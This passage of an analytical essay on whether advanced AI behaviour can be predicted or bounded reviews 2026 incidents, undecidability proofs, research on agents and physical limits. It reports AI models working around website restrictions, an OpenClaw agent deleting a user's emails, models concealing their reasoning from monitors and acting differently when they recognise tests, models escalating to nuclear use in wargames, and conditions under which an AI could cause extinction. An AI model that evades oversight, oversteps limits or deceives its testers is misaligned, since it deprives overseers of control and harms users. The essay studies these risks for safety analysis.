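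Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of the wrong goal. This is useful evidence against the picture of a single-minded machine, but it doesn't rule out serious harm from a small bias, which can be hard to see in any one decision and still determine the combined result of many. Over 100 days, the larger model at the waterworks would add about 200 units too many, while the daily scatter, if independent, would mostly cancel out and leave a standard deviation of 40. The incoherence of the total is about 4%, compared with 80% for a single day.

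The measure also can't be used to tell whether a rare failure is purposeful. An agent that gets the dose exactly right 99 times in 100 and overshoots by 100 units once has a bias of 1 and a variance of 99. Its incoherence is therefore 99%, whether the overshoot was a slip or a competent attempt at poisoning.

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where what developers reward is close to what they want. They warn that if the reward is wrong, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as other errors shrink. Marklund and colleagues' proof about flawed goals concerns this situation. The models Hägele and colleagues tested are also well behind those of late 2026, which take far longer sequences of actions.

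### Failures of newer models

Several events in 2026 show that training is still far from reliably producing the behaviour developers want. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

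These incidents are strong evidence against relying on a model's disposition to respect limits. They are much weaker evidence that a model might do anything, because they follow a common pattern. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, and an agent trained this way might well treat a restriction as another obstacle. Anthropic could restrict access without first explaining the misbehaviour, as OpenAI could when it paused its long-running model.

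OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. The model evidently had different dispositions from the ones OpenAI had tried to give it. OpenAI found the problem through testing before release, which suggests that the bad conduct was regular enough to detect. But we can't infer from one success how often such tests fail, because a fault that every test missed would not have stopped a release.

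Testing may also be getting harder. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve difficult problems without showing their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their visible reasoning reveals. This makes the constraints on their behaviour harder to verify, but does not loosen them. Marks and colleagues hope that researchers will be able to find familiar traits inside the networks instead, but the institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

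### From simulated crises to real ones

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave differently in a real situation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows how much behaviour can change even between two versions of a test. Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

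| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out three games in which a model played against itself.)

Each model had a recognisable style. Claude's actions matched its announced intentions when little was at stake and exceeded them once the crisis turned nuclear, but it never chose all-out war. Gemini was erratic throughout. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time, but it used them in every game with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Older models from the same companies showed similar styles in an earlier tournament, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in a simpler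 game, so the differences are unlikely to be pure chance.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government would let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because political leaders don't hand over their most important decisions. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never have that authority, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. The commentary argues that the greater risks are that AI will intensify arms races, mislead human leaders and guide weapons that leave them less time to think.

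This is a good reason not to read Payne's figures as a forecast of nuclear war. But it depends on limiting the models' access, and doesn't show that their tendencies would be harmless in the many military tasks for which governments do use AI. It also doesn't settle whether those tendencies come from the models or from the game. Payne gave the models fictional roles, including a risk-taking leader, and under the persona theory we would expect a language model to act as that character would in a story. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the plot.

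The players themselves had to predict a rival's behaviour under new conditions from its past behaviour. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 then escalated drastically, and the game's random accidents turned its choice into all-out nuclear war. An analyst who had studied GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline could easily have made the same mistake, because its pattern of behaviour depended on whether there was a deadline.

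## Can anyone work out in advance what a very capable system will do?

Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2 by extrapolating from too little evidence, and an analyst with records of more games might have done better. Some researchers make the stronger claim that no amount of observation or analysis could reveal in advance what a sufficiently capable system will do. Several of their arguments rest on mathematical proofs, but the proofs usually establish less than people infer from them.

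### Knowing the result but not the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the point more exact, and Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they couldn't have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would play to win, and the stronger they made it, the surer they could be that it would win.

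A hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, playing each legal move with the probability you would give to Deep Blue playing it. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but your forecast of the result is very different. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, and your chances are worse than you had thought, whereas the same surprise from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

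We can be very unsure of a system's next step and still be confident about where it will end up. Arbital uses this to reject the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. In chess, we can be confident because we know what each player wants, since the rules define winning. For a system with unknown goals, we would have to rely on the methods that are useful for most goals, and the theorems about random goals only partly support this approach. The starting position matters too, since a much stronger player who begins without a queen can lose. A forecast of the result also may not help anyone prevent it. For example, a bank could be sure that a skilled thief will get in and still not know which door to reinforce.

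The Arbital page *Vinge's Principle* extends the point to agents that build other agents. An agent that builds a more capable successor has to trust it on general grounds, without knowing its specific actions in advance.

All this concerns prediction by unaided thought. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue and a fast enough computer can find its next move by running the copy. Running a copy may not work for programs in general, because the copy may never finish.

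### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will halt or run forever. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue predicts, so the catalogue must be wrong about that book. Similarly, a program that contains a copy of a halting predictor can make the prediction about itself wrong by doing the opposite.

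Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One example is "never produces a harmful output". The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length, which is easy to check.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose we had a perfect harm checker, a program that could determine, for any program and input, whether running it would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T halts on I. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether T halts, for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. The paper defines containment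 as stopping a system whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. That requires a perfect harm checker, so no program can guarantee it.

The words "and letting it run otherwise" are essential to the proof. The theorem doesn't rule out a gate that stops every program it can't prove harmless. Such a gate would never let a harmful program through, but it would also stop some harmless ones, perhaps most of them. The proof also has little to do with intelligence, since the program that defeats the checker just runs another program and then does harm. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of ordinary programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that these programs are safe. They may be right to doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but the theorem is no reason to treat the two differently.

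A more recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, concludes from the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Undecidability alone doesn't imply this. For example, a payroll computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but its owners know it will calculate wages at the end of the month.

### Proofs about particular programs

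People can prove things about a particular program even without a general test. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a "busy beaver", a program that halts after writing at least as many symbols as any other halting program of its size. No general method can recognise one. In 2016 they reported that about 40 programs with five internal states remained unresolved, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

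Melo and colleagues stress that the undecidability results are about arbitrary AIs. No method works for every possible AI, but developers can choose to build one that people can check. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and its last step turns any number below 0 into 0 and any number above 1 into 1. We know without testing it that it will never output 7, whatever picture it is given. A more ambitious approach is to add a judge that inspects every output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. The combined system would satisfy the judge every time, provided that the model and the judge always finish running, but the hard part is writing a judge that recognises harm.

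Even simple guarantees can take a great deal of computation to check. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size, so in principle we could try every input. But an input of 300 bits, about 37 characters of plain text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. More efficient methods divide the inputs into regions where the network behaves simply. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a family of networks with 2ˢ such regions, and any checker must inspect at least half of them, which is about 550 billion when s = 40. These results describe worst cases, as Großmann says of hardness results in general in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), and they don't show that every network or every property is hard to check. But they make it unlikely that anyone will find a single procedure to certify whatever system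 a company trains.

Agents add another difficulty. An earlier version of Melo and colleagues' paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), points out that a guarantee about each output of a language model doesn't cover an agent that calls the model repeatedly. The agent may never stop, and a series of outputs that each look harmless may do harm together. Limiting the number of steps ensures that the agent stops, but doesn't rule out this combined harm.

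Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that exhaustive search can in principle verify one fixed, finite system, but proves that no program can tell in general whether a safe system will remain safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do. This goes further than his theorem, which assumes a method of self-modification that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A system that accepted only changes with a proof of safety would not meet that assumption, but it would have to give up every improvement it couldn't prove safe, and competitors might not wait for proof. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that his result doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

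### Systems that keep surprising their observers

Some systems are unpredictable by design. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by how well an observer can predict the things it produces, such as designs, proofs or strategies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

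E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Outputs are harder to predict the further they are beyond the last one an observer has seen, so an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given future output. Suppose the error in predicting output T after seeing t outputs is T − t. After ten outputs, the observer's error is 5 for the fifteenth and 10 for the twentieth. After eighteen outputs, the error for the twentieth has fallen to 2.

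To be open-ended, a system must be both novel and learnable to an observer. A television showing random static soon stops being novel, because the observer learns that it is all static. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, since past channels don't help the observer predict the next. The successive versions of AlphaGo meet both conditions for human experts, who improve by studying its games and still lose to later versions. A system can also stop being open-ended. AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training.

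Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that models trained on a fixed set of data are not, at least for an observer who could model that data. If they are right, a superintelligence would be somewhat unpredictable. But their definition is about prediction and doesn't require an unlimited range of behaviour. AlphaGo, for example, never makes an illegal move, and all its surprising strategies are ways to win at Go. A system would even stop being open-ended for people if they could no longer understand what it produced, because they couldn't learn from it.

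Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026, first posted in 2025) that open-ended agents are inherently hard to make safe, because a safety test covers the outputs that testers can foresee and such an agent will eventually produce others. They therefore treat safety as something that can change over time, so a safety certificate may expire. They think today's agents with long-term memory already have some of this problem. One agent running on software called OpenClaw had instructions to ask before acting. The software dropped the instruction when the agent's working memory filled up, and the agent began deleting its user's emails.

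The case for repeated testing is good, but novelty doesn't imply danger. A program that composes ever stranger melodies may become less predictable without becoming more harmful. Sheth and colleagues themselves say that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment. The deleted emails are also weak evidence about open-endedness, because deleting emails isn't new behaviour. A confirmation step outside the agent's memory would probably have prevented the deletion.

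Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, were more open to the possibility of prediction. Small changes at the start of an open-ended search can have large effects later, but the search may still have regularities at a higher level. Biologists similarly disagree about whether evolution would produce human-level intelligence again if life started over, and experiments and natural cases have not settled the question.

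### What past behaviour reveals about new conditions

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much observers can infer about an agent in an environment where they haven't seen it act. The paper assumes that the agent has a world model and takes whichever action the model predicts will turn out best. Observers can see the agent's decisions and their results in a familiar environment, but they can't look inside the agent. The paper also assumes that the agent is "grounded" in the familiar environment, meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision there are correct.

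In a version of their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Its owners want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds blood pressure at a particular level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that level naturally. A worked for all of them and B for half. Nobody has seen how either treatment works at that level in the other 60%, so the AI could predict any success rate for them. Its overall expected success rate could therefore be from 40% to 100% for A and from 20% to 80% for B. These ranges overlap, so observers can't tell which treatment it will choose.

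If z is the condition that the change imposes on everyone, the agent's expected success rate for a treatment lies between

P(success and z) and P(success and z) + 1 − P(z)

where both probabilities come from patients who had that treatment in the familiar environment. The more common the condition was there, the narrower the range. Suppose that 90% of patients had that blood pressure, that 70% of those on A both had it and recovered, and that the figure for B was 40%. The ranges are then 70–80% for A and 40–50% for B, and observers can be sure that the AI won't choose B.

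This works only because observers know exactly what will change. Suppose they know only that something will affect patients' blood pressure, as when the AI moves to another hospital. Bellot and colleagues proved that observers then can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen. The AI might believe, for example, that B would cure all of the new hospital's patients with a given reading and A would cure none, or the reverse. Some information about the new hospital helps. If observers know that 90% of its patients have that reading, they can tell that the AI won't expect A to do more than 55 percentage points worse than B for those patients. The limit would be 100 points without that information, and it was 40 with the drug.

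The calculation also assumes that observers can measure what the agent is trying to achieve. If its real aim might be unrelated to the results they record, they again can't rule anything out. But if the aim is at least 90% likely to be satisfied whenever the recorded result is good, the bounds are only somewhat wider than before.

Security planners often ask how a system would behave after a change they can describe only in part, such as being put in charge of the power grid. They can't answer this from its past behaviour alone, even if the system is perfectly rational and well informed. They can make better predictions if they specify the change more exactly, test the system in several environments or find out how it works inside.

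### Can finite tests verify alignment?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that none of this would be enough. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an article in Scientific American, he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over them at a certain time, and then to lie. Until that time, both rules fit all the evidence. A model can face an unlimited number of situations, but researchers can test only a tiny share of them, and no test has given a model real power over humanity. Arvan concludes that researchers can never verify that a model is aligned, and that society will have to rely on deterrence and policing, as it does with people.

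Arvan is right that no finite set of tests can logically exclude the second rule, but the same is true of all predictions from experience. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with "grue", a word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet nobody expects to find blue ones. Arvan's remedy has the same problem, because an AI that has always responded to deterrence might have learned to respond to it only until a certain date.

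The usual reply, which critics also made to counting arguments, is that rules that fit the evidence equally well need not be equally likely. Tests that both rules pass don't change the odds between them, so the odds depend on the inductive bias of training. Bellot and colleagues likewise describe two assumptions, that an agent is rational and that it has a causal model of the world, as "powerful constraints" on its behaviour.

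A preference for simple rules may not be enough on its own to predict that a system will stay honest. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its weight, and specifying a date takes 20 bits. A rule of telling the truth until a particular date and then lying would have about a millionth of the weight of a rule of always telling the truth. But there are about a million such dates, so all the dated rules together would weigh as much as the honest rule if the date were the only extra information they needed. If describing the switch from truth to lies takes another ten bits, their combined weight falls to about a thousandth of the honest rule's. Whether simplicity favours honesty therefore depends on how much extra machinery deception needs, which researchers would have to find out by studying networks.

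*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves that, when planning from limited data, no useful guarantee can hold for every system that fits the data if the model's error can take any value away from the tested points. If the error changes smoothly from point to point, a guarantee is possible, though some uncertainty remains. Tests can therefore support predictions about new situations only when combined with an assumption about how the system behaves between and beyond the tests.

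If a model passes 30,000 independent tests without a failure, and future uses resemble those tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 10,000 uses. A model used a million times a day could still fail up to about 100 times a day.

Arvan's argument is harder to answer when a model could gain power over people, because that situation would not resemble the tests. The rule "lie once you have power" is less arbitrary than a rule about a date, since any schemer would have a reason to follow it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. To discount the possibility that a model is waiting for power, researchers would need evidence that training disfavours that kind of rule. The regularities they have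 found so far come from models that had little real power to gain.

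## What is beyond even a superintelligence?

Some things will be impossible for a powerful AI system whatever its goals are, even if nobody can verify what it will try to do. A planner who knew these limits could rely on them without knowing the system's goals. But real limits are hard to tell from tasks that nobody has managed yet.

### Proven limits and believed limits

Some limits have been mathematically proved, while others are accepted only because nobody has found a way past them. AI overturned one of these unproved limits in 2026. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, and mathematicians had gradually reduced this to about n log n. Experts widely believed that no method could do better, as the mathematician David Harvey noted in October. That month, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps. The computer scientist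 Scott Aaronson discussed the result in *The Mathocalypse*.

Experts made the opposite mistake about matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later work lowered it to just above 2.37 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). Mathematicians had long conjectured that the exponent could come down almost to 2, which would make multiplying two matrices nearly as fast as writing down their entries.

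In October 2026, OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for other researchers. In November, the company proved that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how this overturns the conjecture that the exponent is 2. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked proof, and two separate checking programs accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). For very large matrices, doubling the size multiplies the work by 8 with the school method and by about 4.8 with the best possible method, compared with about 4 if the conjecture had been true.

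Experts had wrongly believed in one limit and missed another, so their beliefs are a weak guide to what a superintelligence could do, at least in this kind of mathematics. The theorem is a much better guide because it covers every method that any person or machine could find. But it covers only the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply arbitrary matrices as they grow. A machine could still use faster chips, exploit patterns in particular matrices, accept an approximate answer or find a way to do the job without multiplying matrices.

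Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, makes a similar point about computer security. A very advanced AI is unlikely to break a hard limit, but it may find an unexpected way to make the limit's assumptions false. For example, a computer making a trillion guesses a second would need about 7,500 years on average to find a random 12-character password chosen from the 94 characters on a standard keyboard. Intelligence doesn't reduce the number of guesses, because a random password has no pattern to discover. But an intelligent attacker could trick the owner into revealing the password. Engineers can likewise prove that software is secure, but the proof depends on assumptions, such as that the hardware works properly. Lohn thinks such proofs are still useful, because defenders then only have to protect the assumptions.

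Most of the encryption in use today has no such proof. Experts only believe that it is hard to break, so a sufficiently intelligent AI might break it. The clearest recent test concerns lattice cryptography, which is intended to resist quantum computers and relies on difficult problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows far more slowly with problem size than exponential time.

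The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break the two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the panel expects the attack to improve. NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, said it remained confident in them. Three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The standards' security still depends on nobody finding a better attack, so a planner shouldn't treat it as a hard limit.

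Other assumed limits may also turn out to be wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved assumption that computer scientists use to estimate how hard many other problems are.

### Limits from physics and engineering

No computer can send information faster than light, and physics also limits how fast matter can compute and how much information fits into a given space. Most of these limits are far above the human level. Takahashi roughly estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. That is about 350,000 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. The real margin is smaller if one calculation erases many bits, but physics clearly doesn't stop machines from matching the brain's efficiency.

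The speed of light may matter sooner, because a system can't respond as a whole faster than signals can cross it. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. A mind spread across the planet would need more than 130 milliseconds to send a signal to its far side and get a reply, while Takahashi puts the response time of the human brain at about 100 milliseconds. The system could let local copies act alone, but they would sometimes act on different information. A theorem about distributed computers shows that if the connection between copies fails, they must either stop answering some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers.

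Takahashi calls this constraint locality. Locality and the energy needed for computing are the most clearly physical of Takahashi's six constraints. The other four (autonomy, self-improvement, new hardware and a lead over rivals) are less rigid. A machine can redesign itself more easily if its design splits into modules, because searching for a better module is much less work than searching for a better overall design. New hardware takes longer, since chips that use new physical effects require experiments, and a simulation detailed enough to replace those experiments generally runs slower than the real process.

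Takahashi expects that a slight lead over rivals won't be enough for a machine to dominate them, because in many problems the work grows exponentially with how far ahead one looks. If each further step multiplies the work by ten, a machine with a thousand times its rival's computing power can look only three steps further ahead. But a machine that gained a large lead by luck might make it permanent before the others caught up.

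Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with what might overcome each:

| Bottleneck | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, AI-generated data and learning by interaction |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up with demand | Income from AI and more efficient methods |
| Present kinds of neural network turn out to be insufficient | Further research, perhaps with help from AI |
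| Research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries | More capable and more numerous AI researchers |
| AI can't form concepts that humans don't already have | Learning directly from the world, or large groups of AIs |
| Nobody can measure superhuman ability well enough to improve it | AI that helps to write and score the tests |
| Governments or the public deliberately slow AI down | Commercial and international competition |

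None of these is a hard limit, and Genewein and colleagues treat the importance of each as an open question. For instance, they cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people would take years. An organisation with AI researchers as good as human ones could run 18 times as many within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more. But extra researchers wouldn't speed up a chemical reaction or a clinical trial.

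### Experiment as a bottleneck

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) builds a theory on this last point. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity however brilliant he was, because he lacked the mathematics it required and the measurements that prompted it. A superintelligence would likewise start from what people know at the time. It could propose new ideas very quickly, but it would have to wait for experiments to show which were right. Physicists, for example, predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012.

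In Luuk's model, an agent tests one hypothesis at a time, and a share r of the available hypotheses are productive. The agent's skill, b, is the probability that it picks the best one. Otherwise it picks at random, which succeeds with probability r. Its chance of a productive test is therefore b + (1 − b)r. An agent with skill b₁ makes progress faster than an agent with skill b₂ by a factor of

M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

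Suppose a superintelligence has a skill of 0.9, an ordinary researcher has a skill of 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is productive. M is then 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. If half of the hypotheses are productive, M falls to about 1.7, because even random guesses often succeed. As productive hypotheses become rarer, M rises towards a limit of 9, the ratio of the two skills.

The length of each test also matters. If a project needs ten discoveries, each dependent on the one before, and every test takes a month, the ordinary researcher will need about 53 months on average and the superintelligence about 11. An agent that always chose correctly would still need ten months.

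Luuk also ran simulations in which agents explored 100 linked hypotheses mixed with 900 worthless ones. They knew 10% of the linked hypotheses at the start and had to confirm some of the others before they could test the rest. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. In some runs, an agent needed authorisation to test ten of the hypotheses on which the most others depended. Authorisation made those tests take 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. These are the average times that agents took to make every discovery open to them:

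| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the physical setting, both agents took almost a hundred times as long, so the superintelligent agent kept its relative advantage. Most of the extra time came from slower tests, though the physical problems were also somewhat more complex. Authorisation delays reduced the advantage, and Luuk concludes that they slow superintelligent agents disproportionately.

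This is true of the ratios, but it could mislead a planner. In the digital setting, the delays added 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and about 56 to the ordinary agent's. The proportional increase was larger for the superintelligent agent only because it needed so little time without delays. It still finished well before an ordinary agent that faced no delays. The delays gave people extra time, which is useful only if someone is watching and can intervene.

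### How much depends on the definition of skill?

The ceiling of 9 follows from how Luuk defines skill. Skill is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and Luuk assumes a skill of 0.1 for the ordinary agent rather than measuring real scientists. If ordinary researchers picked the best hypothesis only once in a thousand attempts, the same formula would raise the ceiling to 900. In Luuk's simulations, the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast as one that chose almost at random. We therefore can't use the model to work out how much faster than human scientists a superintelligence would be.

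Luuk also assumes that intelligence has no effect on the tests. A real superintelligence might design one experiment that settled several questions, build a better instrument or run many laboratories in parallel. Luuk replies that someone would first have to test any new instrument, and that parallel experiments can't remove the wait when each one depends on the last. These replies are reasonable, but they don't re-establish the upper limit. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out. The simulation also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, and competition between agents.

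These objections still allow the weaker claim that a project can't finish until it has completed the longest chain of tests it really needs. For some projects, that chain may be short. If people already know enough to build a particular weapon, a superintelligence might only have to combine that knowledge. Luuk accepts this possibility and argues that the bottleneck would then be getting control of the necessary equipment and systems.

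Digital domains are the main exception, as Luuk concedes, because machines can run experiments there at the speed of computers. Mathematics doesn't need physical experiments. Many of the most impressive AI results of 2026 came from mathematics and software, where Luuk's argument gives no reason to expect slow progress, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI could advance in medicine or materials science. Cryptography is a dangerous exception because a purely mathematical discovery can make real computer systems vulnerable. Even there, someone has to build a quantum computer before the lattice algorithm can run.

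### Could AI kill every human?

A 2025 RAND study examined whether physical limits would prevent AI from causing human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. The team asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

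The hypothesis held up for nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would probably survive. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This physical constraint depends on the size of today's arsenals, which governments could increase.

The other two threats were harder to rule out. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, and that the main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Survivors matter because a few thousand people could eventually restore the population, and even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, but secret industrial production of much stronger greenhouse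 gases might not. The team had expected to find that extinction was impossible, but concluded that it would be extremely difficult but possible.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need all four of the following to cause human extinction: have that as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep operating after human society had collapsed. None of these requirements is a hard limit. The first concerns the AI's dispositions, and the others depend largely on its abilities and on what people let it access. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

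The study considered only three known threats. A review of known threats can show that extinction may be possible but cannot rule it out, because a superintelligence might find others. The study also set an extremely high standard for extinction. A disease that spared 800,000 people would not meet it, yet preventing such a disease would be an overriding aim of any government.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* also objects that once humans had lost control, they would probably never regain it, so an AI could take as long as it liked to carry out its plans. If so, slow experiments and construction protect people only until they lose control. The observatory adds that an AI in control could, without any new technology, order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done. However, this objection assumes that humans have already lost control,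 and Vermeer's four conditions are mostly about whether an AI could get that far.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A country with nuclear weapons deters attack if it could still retaliate after an enemy struck first. An AI that removed this "second-strike capability" might let one state dominate the others, but Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think AI is unlikely to remove it (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 80,000 Hours podcast, 2026). An attacker could try to destroy the enemy's weapons, cut the links between its leaders and their forces, or shoot down its missiles. Missile defence is the least promising option because a decoy costs less than the interceptor used against it.

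Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the sea distorts it and is full of other noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could respond with jamming or by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Pruet and colleagues give an example of AI speeding up research on undersea sensing, but it leaves out these countermeasures. Missile launchers that travel by road are easier to find, because AI is good at searching satellite images. But the launchers can hide in tunnels or under netting, move at night and travel among decoys.

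The attacker also has to find and destroy almost every launcher. Suppose it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently. The chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6%. For a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance against each one. But the attempts may not be independent, since a breakthrough in detection might reveal every submarine at once, or a hidden flaw in the method might leave many of them undetected. A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous.

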